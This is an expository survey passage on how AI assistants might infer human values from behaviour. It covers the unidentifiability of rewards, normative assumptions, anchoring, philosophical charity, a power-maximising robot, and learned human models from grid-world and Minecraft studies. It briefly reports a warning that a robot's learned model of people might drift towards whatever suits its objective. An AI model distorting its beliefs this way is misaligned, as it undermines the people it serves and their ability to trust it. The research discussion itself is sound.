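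Some reward always fits a person's behaviour. If the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that she takes it, her observed behaviour is exactly optimal under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, and the future makes no difference to her. This is the probabilistic counterpart of pairing the greedy planner with a reward for doing whatever she does.

To get further, economists may treat the discount factor as known and assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They may also assume that the reward of one "anchor" action is known in every state, such as zero for buying nothing. Together with these assumptions, the observed choice probabilities determine all the other rewards. If the anchor is wrong, the model still fits the data perfectly, but its rewards are wrong, and its predictions for new circumstances may be too. Some predictions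 are unaffected by the ambiguity, and Rawat and Rust cite work that identifies which ones. Assuming rational expectations also rules out the planning fallacy as an explanation for the student who misses nine deadlines in ten, since a student with accurate beliefs knew that she would probably be late.

Researchers can also assume the reward and infer a person's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could then infer from serving choices what the servers believed about the effect of serving in each direction.

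The discount factor shows how delicate such inferences are. Economists look for something that changes a person's future rewards without changing her present ones. Suppose that signing a form today brings a woman 3 points tomorrow and costs her 2 the day after, and that this prospect raises the log odds that she signs by 1.08. With β = 1, her discount factor γ has to satisfy

$$3\gamma - 2\gamma^2 = 1.08$$

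Both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.6 satisfy the condition. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) proves that, in general, such a condition leaves a finite set of discount factors that may have more than one member, contrary to a common intuition among economists that it identifies a single value.

Some models add a present-bias factor, which further reduces the weight of everything after today by a fixed proportion. It can account for people who plan to wait a day for an extra $10 and then don't. Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, proves that behaviour determines the discount factor, the present-bias factor and the rewards together if the person foresees her own bias and the problem has a known last period. They can be identified from how her choices change as the end approaches. Abbring,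 Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study people who foresee their bias, with or without a known last period. They find that the two factors are usually identifiable when something shifts only future rewards, but hard to estimate precisely, because such shifts provide little information about the preference reversals that define present bias.

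None of this conflicts with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. An economist who estimates a present-bias factor has already assumed that the woman pursues her rewards, that a couple of numbers describe how she treats the future, and that Gumbel-distributed shocks (the random influences on choice that yield the Boltzmann formula) account for the rest of her behaviour. Those assumptions rule out the indifferent woman and the anti-rational one before any data arrive. If she planned on salad yesterday and wants cake now, her present-bias factor predicts the switch, but the assistant must still judge whether the switch is a mistake or simply what she wants today, which the economist does not need to do.

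## Value judgements inside the human model

If a woman planned yesterday to have salad for lunch but reaches for cake today, an assistant ordering for her has to treat either yesterday's plan or today's appetite as what she really wants. Its human model usually determines which, so the model contains a value judgement even though it looks like ordinary psychology.

### The argument

The claim that human models contain judgements about values rests on four premises:

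1. An assistant can infer a person's reward from her actions only if it has a human model.
2. A human model specifies, for each candidate reward, which actions fall short of it, how often and in which direction. (A model of a perfect chooser specifies that none do.)
3. An action is an error only in relation to what the person really wanted, so a claim about her errors is also a claim about her wants.
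4. Her behaviour fits many different combinations of wants and errors.

The human model therefore contains a judgement about her values that did not come from her behaviour. The fourth premise of this argument is the theorem from the previous section. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumption" for an assumption about the reward or the planner that cannot be learned from observation and that lets an algorithm choose one decomposition over another.

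The choice of human model affects which values an assistant infers, even though the model only describes how people would act if they had certain values. The Boltzmann model, for example, doesn't include the claim that a woman values taste, only that she would rarely take cake if she valued health. But an assistant that uses this model and sees her take cake will conclude that she probably doesn't value health. If the designer had assumed instead that people who value health usually take cake, the assistant would reach the opposite conclusion. Testing these assumptions would require finding people who value health and watching what they eat, but identifying those people already requires deciding which of their meals were lapses.

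Armstrong and Mindermann appeal to David Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought" and put the reward on the "ought" side, although "she wants cake" sounds like a plain fact about her. The reward has two roles in an assistance game. It causes the person's behaviour, through the planner that turns it into action, and it is the standard for judging whether the assistant has helped. The cause is a fact about her that evidence other than behaviour might reveal. Using it as the standard requires a further premise, that the assistant ought to promote whatever causes her behaviour in this way. This premise is easy to accept for someone with one clear desire. But when a smoker wants a cigarette and also wants to stop, both desires are facts about him, and a complete list of such facts would not include which one the assistant should serve.

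### Anchoring

Most people call anchoring a bias. Suppose a man bids £12 for a mug after hearing an irrelevant number, 80, and £8 after hearing 10. Perhaps the mug is worth £10 to him and the numbers pull his bids away from that. Or perhaps he likes to pay prices that resemble numbers he has just heard, so the mug is worth £12 to him after he hears 80 and £8 after he hears 10. If he hears 80 and the seller asks for £11, an assistant that accepts the first explanation declines, and one that accepts the second buys the mug.

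Armstrong wrote in a 2017 blog post, *Normative assumptions*, that he had yet to hear anyone defend the second explanation. He attributes this to how people judge rationality, which he thinks is mostly logic plus a theory of which situations count as the same. A person who prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch is not inconsistent, because everyone accepts that the time of day matters to what people want to eat. The man with the mug looks inconsistent only because people assume that a stray number doesn't matter to the worth of a mug, and that assumption is a value judgement rather than a point of logic.

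Armstrong considers two variations of the experiment. In one, the seller insults or compliments the buyer instead of mentioning a number, and in the other, this exchange is also broadcast to the public. He would bet that people pay more after a compliment than after an insult. Suppose the price shifts by the same amount in all three versions. Armstrong would call the shift a bias when a random number causes it, perfectly rational when the exchange is public, and something in between when the insult or compliment is private. The pattern in the data is the same in each version, so the difference in his judgements must come from his view of whether numbers, flattery and reputation are worth caring about.

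Textbooks often use a money pump to prove that a pattern of choice is irrational. A money pump is a series of trades that each look attractive to the person but together leave her poorer. A commenter on Armstrong's post points out that this proof also needs a value judgement, because someone who enjoyed making the choices could rationally keep paying for them, as people do for other pleasures. To prove that anchoring is irrational, we therefore have to assume that nobody enjoys being anchored. That is surely true, but no series of trades can establish it.

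### What Alice wants

The poker example from the previous section makes the same trouble without any irrationality. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat Alice's, so for either motive her best move depends on whether she thinks he has them:

| | Alice thinks Bob's hand is weaker | Alice thinks Bob has the tens |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the money | call | fold |
| Wants to please Bob | fold | call |

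Alice's call rules out two of the four cells, leaving one for each motive. If Bob then turns over two tens, Alice has either lost money she wanted or got the result she wanted. If an observer allows for mistakes, the other two cells become possible again. For example, Alice might have wanted the money and suspected the tens, but called in the excitement of the moment.

Asking Alice what she wants may not help, because people have good reasons to lie about poker strategy and attraction. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that anyone who knew a real Alice could tell what she wants by watching her in other situations, such as when she knew Bob's cards. They add that people who read each other this way are already making many normative assumptions, for instance that what Alice wants from Bob doesn't change whenever she learns his cards.

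### Armstrong's candidates

If such assumptions are unavoidable, a designer can at least look for good ones. Armstrong first suggests assuming that expressions of regret are accurate. People use regret to interpret themselves, and he thinks regret about one's own action ("Why didn't I stop to think?") is especially useful because it marks the action as a mistake, not just as unlucky.

Suppose a canteen gives a woman cake or salad at random, and she says she is pleased whenever she gets cake and sorry whenever she gets salad. With the regret assumption, the assistant can conclude that she prefers cake, but not that she is rational. She might like cake, want to keep this secret, and be so bad at getting what she wants that she reveals it every time. Armstrong found this gap in a similar example and suggested narrowing it by letting the person influence the outcome. If the woman works to get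 cake and then says she is pleased with it, she is probably rational about both lunch and speech. If she works to avoid cake and then says she is sorry not to have it, she probably isn't rational about both. Over many such trials, even the preference for simple explanations begins to help, because a planner that pursues her wishes in both lunch and speech is simpler than one that pursues them in one and defeats them in the other.

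The assumption that people express regret sincerely fails because they also express or hide it for the benefit of whoever is listening. A dieter may sigh over a cake she loved, and a grandson may pretend to be delighted with an ugly jumper. The assistant could learn the contexts in which regret is sincere, but each one it adds makes its explanation of human behaviour longer and reduces the advantage of that explanation's simplicity. An assistant that relied on regret alone might also learn to prevent regret, for example by ordering dull lunches that nobody complains about.

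His other candidate is the set of stories that people tell about themselves. In these stories a few large emotions, such as shame and joy, matter most, and small isolated preferences count as quirks that a person could lose without becoming someone else. Armstrong thinks this is why anchoring looks like a bias. The experimenter's room is calm and the number has no connection with anything the buyer cares about, so the story contains no desire that could explain the bid. Insults or an audience would add such a desire. He proposes that people first label the main emotions and stories, and that engineers then train an AI system to recognise them. The system would learn from what people say only after that, using those categories to interpret their answers.

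Armstrong admits that this is vague. The stories are inconsistent, and different people and cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently. He expects the method to be more stable than letting a system find its own categories, but this is an untested hunch. The rule about quirks could also do harm. Someone who can't bear different foods touching on her plate has a small, isolated preference with no grand emotion behind it, and an assistant trained on the stories might decide that she would be better off eating mixed foods.

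### Charity

Philosophers worked on a very similar problem in the 1970s. Donald Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) concerns an interpreter who meets speakers of an unknown language. The interpreter can't get evidence about the speakers' detailed beliefs before understanding what they say, so has to work out beliefs and meanings together, much as an assistant has to infer planner and reward together. Lewis's *Radical interpretation* (1974) starts from more basic evidence, with an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and nothing else.

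Davidson and Lewis both relied on a principle of charity. Davidson's interpreter assigns meanings that make as many as possible of the sentences a speaker accepts true. Lewis's interpreter assigns Karl beliefs that are reasonable given his evidence, and beliefs and desires that make sense of his behaviour. Lewis thought of these assumptions as part of what the words "belief" and "desire" mean, although they look normative. *Radical Misinterpretation*, by Elliott, explains that for Lewis a desire is whatever state plays the role that everyday psychology gives to desires, and that this role is largely a rational one. Lewis required only approximate rationality, so Karl can still make mistakes.

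This is the best answer to the anti-rational salad-lover. By Lewis's account, a supposed desire that someone always acts against isn't a desire, so she is a cake-lover who has been wrongly described. No simplicity prior could rule her out so firmly. But assuming near-enough rationality doesn't help with the student who finishes nine papers in ten late, because she makes sense both as someone who misjudges the work and as someone who doesn't mind being late. Elliott reports that Lewis expected everyday psychology to have little definite to offer in rare or unusual cases, but the cases that matter to an assistant aren't unusual.

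Lewis (1983) later added a refinement in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* that bears on individuals with odd habits. He compares Karl to a defective mass-produced calculator. If an internal state means that a certain number is stored in register 17 in every other calculator of that model, it means the same in the faulty one, even if the state no longer behaves normally there. Likewise, Karl may desire fame because he is in the state that counts as desiring fame in people generally, even if his own behaviour wouldn't suggest it. An assistant could use this to interpret a compulsive gambler by the standards of other people. It would first have to decide whether the gambler's kind is humans, gamblers or people raised as he was, and Lewis concedes that this can be unsettled. Where equally good schemes of interpretation conflict, he takes Karl's attitudes to be indeterminate, and suggests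 accepting either only what the schemes agree on or everything that any of them assigns. The first option is more cautious and would suit an assistant, which could act where the schemes agree and ask where they don't.

Davidson was less worried about indeterminacy and compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Centigrade. Doubling every reward is similarly harmless, but attributing a choice to a preference instead of a bias changes what the assistant does, such as which lunch it orders.

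### Purified preferences

Economists have had a similar argument about public policy. Under the traditional method, revealed preference, they assume that people choose rationally and infer their preferences from their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann object that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail. Behavioural economists, who study such failures, needed another way to tell which policies make people better off. A common answer was to estimate the preferences a person would have without her mistakes and treat these purified preferences as the real ones.

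Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), tried to avoid claims about real preferences. In their framework, one option is better than another for a person if she never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the conditions. This requires few psychological assumptions, but it often yields no ranking. If someone takes cake when it is at the front of the counter and salad when the cake is at the back, the framework ranks neither above the other. To recover more rankings, Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst discard choices when evidence other than the choices themselves, such as findings about attention or memory, shows that the person misread the situation. For example, when American visitors to Britain look left and step into traffic coming from the right, the analyst can discard that choice because they misjudged where the traffic would come from.

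The kerb is an easy case because everyone knows that the visitors want to live. The woman at the counter misreads nothing in either layout, so the rule discards neither choice. Armstrong's question about what matters also comes up here, in economists' terms. The framework depends on a judgement from the outset, because somebody has to classify the position of the cake as a surrounding condition and not as part of what she is choosing.

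In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden reject the idea of purification. They argue that it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to think this inner agent exists. They imagine a cafeteria customer whose appetite depends on how the desserts are displayed, then give him unlimited attention, memory and self-control. He might still want cake when it is in front of him and fruit when it isn't, without making any error of reasoning. If so, more evidence may not solve the assistant's problem, because each of its candidate rewards ranks cake and fruit once and for all, and there may be no true reward among them. Sugden would have economists focus on people's opportunities instead of their preferences, and an AI proposal discussed below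 takes a similar approach.

### Brain data and people's own reports

Much of a human model is ordinary psychology, which better data can complete. Experiments can settle how often people's hands slip, how many steps ahead they plan and which options they notice. Brain recordings could also distinguish between two models that predict the same choices, for example by showing whether a woman compares two lunches before she reaches for one.

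*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* allows that an observer might learn more about a person's wants from the brain's internal wiring than from behaviour, but only with extra assumptions. Suppose a scan finds one signal that rises at the sight of cake and a slower one that favours salad. The scan doesn't show whether the fast signal is a desire or an impulse that overrides desires, so a scientist has to decide. Researchers could check how the signals behave in tasks where they know what the participants want, but deciding what the participants want in those tasks also requires a judgement.

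A philosophical argument supports the same conclusion. In *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson consider an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a person and tries to deduce her beliefs and desires with the help of decision theory. Some theorems derive numerical degrees of belief and desire from a person's preferences, provided the preferences obey certain axioms. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that any such method leaves the interpretation undetermined, does not apply to ordinary people, or relies on information the interpreter could not have. They are criticizing a theory of the mind, and an assistant, unlike such a theory, can rely on a fallible guess. But if they are right, the assistant would still have to guess even if it knew every physical fact about the person.

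People's own reports seem more promising, because people at least know what they are talking about, but Armstrong points out that they mislead others and themselves. A designer might collect examples of lies and half-truths and train the assistant to discount such statements, but someone has to label the examples, and those labels are also human statements. If the speakers label their own remarks, the assistant has to trust people whose honesty is already in doubt. If other people do the labelling, their own biases affect which remarks the assistant learns to discount.

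Armstrong then asks whether anyone would accept, as the definition of human values, the output of a model fitted to a great many statements about values and a great many statements about those statements. He thinks it would be of some use but probably has "hideous edge case failures". He has to say "definition" because there is no independent measurement of a person's values to check the output against. This is no reason to ignore what people say. Most people would accept the normative assumption that a person's calm, considered report usually outranks her impulses, and it may be the best assumption available. It still has to be defended as an assumption, though, and the defence quickly gets complicated, as with the smoker who reports that he enjoys smoking.

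### Agreement about biases

Almost everyone who hears about anchoring calls it a bias. If the judgement were arbitrary, one would expect more disagreement.

Armstrong and Mindermann draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Their theorem implies that people, too, cannot learn one another's wants from behaviour alone. Yet people constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn by observation. Oaksford, Yousefi and colleagues provide some evidence about what these assumptions are. In two studies, they tested the principle of charity, which they took to mean that nobody should judge others irrational without an empirically justified account of what those others are doing. The first study suggests that people expect others to reach the same conclusions they would reach from the same information. Observers who all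 interpret others this way will agree, as long as they are alike.

The method may even be reliable, because people share a biology and much of their upbringing, so one person's mind is a decent model of another's. An assistant has no such mind to consult unless someone provides a substitute. Where people agree, a designer can adopt the shared judgement. Few users would object, for example, if their assistant refused to overpay for a mug. This reduces the problem, perhaps to an acceptable level for a shopping assistant.

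People agree least in the cases where an assistant's choice would matter most. They disagree about whether someone who hates losing more than she enjoys winning is making a mistake, about the private compliment in Armstrong's experiment, and about a colleague who works every weekend and says she loves it. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that three charitable interpreters with different desires, beliefs and evidence would interpret the same person in three different ways. A designer who settles such disagreements by majority opinion builds the majority's values into the human model.

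### Moving the judgement into the prior

A designer could perhaps keep value judgements out of the human model by using a neutral model of choice, such as the Boltzmann formula, and putting any opinion about what people really want into the prior.

For a single observation this works perfectly. In the lunch example, the assistant with the contrary human model started with a belief in health of 0.7 and reached 0.95 after one cake. An assistant with the Boltzmann model and β = 2 divides the odds on health by e² when it sees a cake, where the contrary assistant multiplies them by e². To finish in the same place, the Boltzmann assistant must start with odds e⁴ times as high:

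$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times e^4 \approx 127$$

This is a prior of about 0.992. After one cake nobody could tell the two assistants apart, and both order salad. They separate at the next lunch. Here is each one's belief that she values health:

| What she takes | Boltzmann model, prior 0.992 | Contrary model, prior 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Cake, then salad | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Cake, then cake | 0.70 | 0.99 |
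| Cake three times | 0.24 | 0.999 |

When she picks salad, the Boltzmann assistant becomes more confident that she values health, and the contrary assistant becomes less confident. As in the first section, further lunches weaken the influence of the prior, while the effect of the human model accumulates. A strong prior on health can therefore substitute for the belief that her cakes are lapses only for a moment.

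The objection succeeds if the prior instead covers pairs of planner and reward, so that the designer assigns a probability to each combination of what the human wants and how she chooses. Any human model is then a prior that puts all the weight on one planner for each reward, and the choice between calling the judgement a prior or a model is only one of terminology. Armstrong makes the same point about normative assumptions, which he treats as either an extra step in the update or an adjustment to the prior over pairs.

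A designer who puts a prior over human models, instead of assuming one, still makes a value judgement. Suppose the designer thinks nine people in ten choose as the Boltzmann model describes and one in ten follows the contrary model, whatever they value, and keeps the prior of 0.7 on health. After one cake the belief in health is 0.36. If the woman keeps choosing cake, only two explanations remain plausible. She is either a Boltzmann chooser who values taste, with a prior of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, or a contrary chooser who values health, with a prior of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The belief in health therefore settles at 0.07/0.34, or about 0.21. A designer who thought one person in a hundred was a contrary chooser would get about 0.02, and observing more of her lunches would never settle which designer was right.

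### An assistant that infers no reward

An assistant that never tries to find out what a person wants would seem to avoid the problem entirely. Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose one in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. Their robot tries to increase people's power, meaning the ability to reach a wide range of possible goals, without forming beliefs about which goal anyone has. One of their reasons is that human preferences change and observers cannot identify them.

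A goal in their framework is an event that a person might want to bring about. For each possible goal g, the robot estimates the probability V(g) that she would achieve it if she had it. Her power is

$$W = \log_2 \sum_{g} V(g)^{\zeta}$$

where ζ is a number above 1, which makes reliable options worth more than uncertain ones. If she can choose freely among k goals and is certain to achieve whichever she picks, her power is log₂ k, so two lunches give her 1 bit and four give her 2. The robot then maximises, approximately, a total over all people and times that gives extra weight to those with little power. In a small simulated grid, Heitzig and Potham put a simulated human behind a locked door. In each of five training runs the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and step out of the way, though nobody had told it where the human wanted to go.

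This removes the need to judge whether the cake she ate was a mistake, because the robot doesn't infer what she wanted. But the robot still needs a human model, because V(g), the probability that she would reach a goal, depends on how well she would pursue it. The paper's model assumes that a person sometimes follows a habit or social norm and otherwise chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with fixed beliefs about what other people will do.

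Those assumptions shape how much freedom she gets. Suppose that the robot can set the length of a menu and that each dish satisfies a different possible goal. Whatever she wants, she finds the right dish among k with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), so a longer menu offers more goals and a greater chance of picking the wrong dish. Heitzig and Potham show that power is greatest at about

$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

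With ζ = 2, the value used in the experiment, the robot offers two dishes to a woman whose β is 1, six if her β is 2 and nineteen if it is 3. It hands over something she could harm herself with only if it estimates that she is rational enough to be unlikely to do so. It also asks her to confirm a command more often the higher its estimate of her error rate, and in one minimal case with an error rate of 10 per cent it asks twice before obeying. If the robot underestimates her rationality, it therefore offers her fewer dishes and asks for more confirmations than it would with an accurate estimate.

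Estimating β brings back the calibration problem from the second section. Someone also has to decide which goals count as separate. If wrapper colour makes two cakes separate goals, adding a blue-wrapped cake to a counter with salad and a red-wrapped cake raises a person's power from 1 bit to about 1.6, as much as adding soup would. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the goals from what language models have learned about people in general, which would at least avoid modelling each person's desires.

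Heitzig and Potham's robot assumes that people expect it to do the worst thing it has not promised to avoid. They chose this assumption "not for realism" but because it gives the robot a reason to make promises, such as labelling its buttons and then doing what the labels say. They intend their other behavioural assumptions to be accurate, but warn that during training the robot's model of the world, especially of how people behave, might drift towards whatever is convenient for its objective. They call for independent teams to attack the whole approach before anyone relies on it.

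## Learning the human model from data

Designers specified most of the human models discussed so far by hand. They can also learn a model from data, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone is not enough, however much of it is recorded. Any method that learns a human model therefore needs an extra assumption that the observed behaviour can't test. The methods differ mainly in what they assume and in whether anyone can know that the assumption is true.

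### Biases with names

One approach is to name the biases a person might have and estimate how strong each one is. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman (2016) did this for hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Each hypothesis in such a model specifies a person's preferences, her beliefs and how steeply she discounts the future, so Bayesian inference estimates all three together.

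A simple hyperbolic model gives a reward that is d days away a weight of 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. In the earlier choice between $100 and $110, a hyperbolic discounter prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days whatever her k, but she takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow only if k is above 0.1. If a person makes both choices, and neither is a random slip, the assistant has learned that her bias is large enough to put k above 0.1.

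This works because nobody doubts that she prefers more money to less. Inferring what someone wants for lunch is harder. Suppose a woman enjoys cake immediately but benefits from salad the next day. She orders salad when she chooses a day ahead but takes cake when she is at the counter. If k is 1, her choices imply that the benefit of salad is between 1.5 and 2 times the pleasure of cake. If k is 0.2, the ratio is between about 1.17 and 1.2. Salad is worth more than cake for every positive k, so an assistant that assumes she has only this bias and maximizes her undiscounted rewards will always order salad. This conclusion depends on the model, because if the designer had allowed her tastes to change overnight, cake could be what she wants today.

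People also differ in whether they foresee their own impatience. Economists call discounters who foresee it sophisticated and those who don't naive. In one of Shah and colleagues' example grids, a small reward lies near the route to a large one. The naive discounter gives in and stays at the small reward, while the sophisticated one takes a longer and more dangerous path around it. The detour is very informative, because someone who mainly wanted the small reward would go to it, and someone who could resist it would take the shorter route past it.

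False beliefs have a similar effect. Suppose a woman walks to a bakery that closed last week. An assistant that assumes she knows it has closed has to conclude that she likes the walk. If its model allows her to be mistaken, the most likely explanation is that she wants bread. That explanation becomes much less likely if she goes back the next day.

Researchers have built similar models for risk aversion, for occasional large errors and for people who misunderstand what their own actions do. An assistant using one of these models can detect only the biases the model includes. It attributes the effects of any other bias to an included one or to the person's values, as in the case of the student whose draft the assistant deleted.

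### A planner made of a neural network

Shah and colleagues tested the alternative in 2019 by learning the planner. They used a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers carry out approximately the steps of a standard planning algorithm. It takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. The network is differentiable, meaning that a computer can calculate how a small change to any weight or input would alter the output. Training can therefore adjust either the planner or the rewards, holding the other fixed, until the planner reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour.

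To get around the theorem, they assumed that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar tasks. They describe this as a strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb in different kinds of task. As the walks to the bakery showed, it also doesn't exclude the reversed reward. They therefore needed a further assumption, and tried two, each with its own algorithm:

1. The observer knows what the demonstrator wants in some of the tasks. The algorithm trains the planner on those tasks, freezes it and infers the rewards in the others.
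2. The demonstrator is close to optimal. The algorithm generates random maps and rewards, trains the network to copy a perfect planner on them, and uses it to make a first guess at the demonstrator's rewards. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour.

The simulated demonstrators moved around 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Moves sometimes slipped sideways. One demonstrator was optimal, and five were biased: a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic planner that looked only a few steps ahead, an overconfident one that underestimated the chance of slipping, and an underconfident one that overestimated it. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The algorithms received 8,000 demonstrations, and the first algorithm knew the rewards for 7,000 of them.

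As a control, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to copy either an optimal or a Boltzmann demonstrator, and then inferred rewards as if that model were right. They also tried an exact planner in place of the network, softened slightly so that they could differentiate it. The score was the reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaging their results over the two groups of demonstrators gives:

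| Human model | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, learned from near-optimality | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner, assumes near-perfect choice | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Both learned planners beat both fixed assumptions on average, as Shah and colleagues had expected. Most of the gain came from learning whether the demonstrator was noisy. Without noise, the learned planners did no better than the network that assumed an optimal demonstrator, although five of the six demonstrators were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator often still reaches the best square, and that an assistant that knows where this square is gets most of the reward. Learning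 the bias itself helped most with the noisy hyperbolic discounters. The planner trained on known rewards scored almost 99 per cent with them, compared with about 76 per cent for the Boltzmann assumption.

Shah and colleagues concluded that the harm from using an approximate planner far outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. They based this on the results for the optimal demonstrator, described in the second section. The table supports their conclusion for the other demonstrators without noise, but not for the noisy ones. The exact planner scored only 8.7 per cent with a demonstrator whose only fault was Boltzmann noise. An exact planner is therefore the better choice only if its designer already has a good idea of how noisy the person is.

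Shah and colleagues also ran the second algorithm without first training the network to copy a perfect planner. An agent using the inferred rewards then obtained only 2.6 per cent of the maximum reward, compared with 88.5 per cent when the network had the initial training. But when they moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, the version without initial training predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves better than any other, with 72.4 per cent correct. The version with initial training predicted 63.6 per cent correctly. The exact planner predicted only 25.7 per cent, partly because several moves are often equally good. As in Milli and Dragan's counterexample, choosing the best predictor would have meant choosing the worst inferred rewards.

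### Imitation plus search

Shah and colleagues had no human data, and thought agents would need something between pure learning and a list of known biases. Laidlaw and colleagues used a compromise of this kind in 2025. In their human model, a search algorithm plans towards the goal, and a neural network trained on people's moves steers the search towards what people tend to do.

Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses in Minecraft. In half of the sessions the participant worked alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. The participant saw the target house as a transparent blueprint, which the helper could not see. They built eight human models from these recordings and the game itself. Two used reinforcement learning to build as well as possible, and one of these approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three learned to imitate the recorded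 moves, one from the solo sessions, one from the assisted sessions and one from both. The other three each added search to one of the imitators.

They scored each model on how well it predicted people's moves, using cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the moves people made. They also compared how quickly each model built houses alone. These are the results for the four most informative models:

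| Human model | Cross-entropy, people building alone | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, roughly Boltzmann | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning with search | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with search, all sessions | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real participants | – | 80% | 95% |

The models that only pursued reward predicted people badly and built much faster than people did. The imitator predicted best but built more slowly than people, probably because its small errors accumulated. Adding search made the predictions slightly worse but brought the building speed close to people's. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant on each model and tested it with all the others. The models with search did best, so the researchers chose the last one in the table, although it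 was not the best predictor.

They also found that a model with a memory of earlier moves predicted people better than one given only the current state of the house. The memory may let the model infer how skilled a particular player is, which a single β for everyone would not capture.

In the test with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human, in random order. Participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the new assistant than alone. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections. When a participant broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, the assistant removed the others.

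This is the best evidence in this section that a learned human model can help real people, but it is limited evidence about their values. The human model can link moves to goals only because the participants saw a blueprint, so Laidlaw and colleagues knew the goal behind every recorded move. Shah and colleagues' first algorithm also assumes known rewards. Any departure from the blueprint counts as an error by definition. If a participant added a window because she liked windows, the model would have learned that people sometimes place glass by mistake.

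The tests with real people also used assigned houses. They show that the assistant can infer which house a person is building, but they don't test whether it could infer what house she would like to live in. The results would extend to her own preferences only if people pursue their own goals the way they pursue assigned ones. Calibrating β on known rewards relies on the same assumption.

A model that learns to predict people's moves without seeing their goals has no reward parameter. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one on 10,000 simulated building sessions with the blueprint removed, and had it act only when it was confident about the next move. It built 2.3 per cent of the house, compared with 26 per cent for their main assistant. The comparison is imperfect because the main assistant was also trained to be helpful, but predicting someone's next move well is evidently not enough to help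 them much.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chat assistants. One language model would simulate a person with a written task, and another would judge whether the conversation had completed it. The task descriptions would then be the known goals, and the first model's simulation of how people pursue them would be the human model.

### People who are still learning

The methods described so far assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same. Someone who is new to films may try several genres before she finds that she prefers thrillers, and a film recommender that takes her early choices at face value will infer the wrong preferences. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer about someone who is still learning. The observer sees the learner's choices but not the rewards, which only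 the learner sees.

They first assume only that she eventually does well. Formally, she is a no-regret learner: if R is her reward and a_t her choice at time t, then

$$\max_{a}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(a)\ -\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(a_t)\ \le\ f(T)$$

where f(T) grows more slowly than T. The sum on the left is what she loses by not having made the best single choice from the start, so her average loss per choice shrinks towards zero.

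An observer who assumes this can learn only her favourite option in each situation. For example, suppose the woman takes cake at every lunch. She has no regret if cake is worth 1 and everything else 0, or if all the dishes are worth the same. Whatever values the observer guesses, the guess is wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of these cases, and more lunches don't reduce the error. But it is easy to learn what to order. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an assistant that always orders whatever she chose last time loses at most 1 point more in total than the bound on her own loss.

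The assumption that people eventually do well excludes the anti-rational salad-lover, who keeps choosing against their own preferences, the student who keeps missing deadlines she wanted to meet, and the smoker who wants to stop but never does. An assistant that makes this assumption has to treat any mistake people don't grow out of as a preference.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then make a stronger assumption, that at each moment she chooses by the Boltzmann formula from her current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates approach the true ones. The observer can now recover all the rewards from how often she picks each option. If p(a) is the share of her choices that went to option a, and there are n options, the estimate is

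$$\hat R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log p(a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} \log p(a')\Big) + \frac{\sigma}{n}$$

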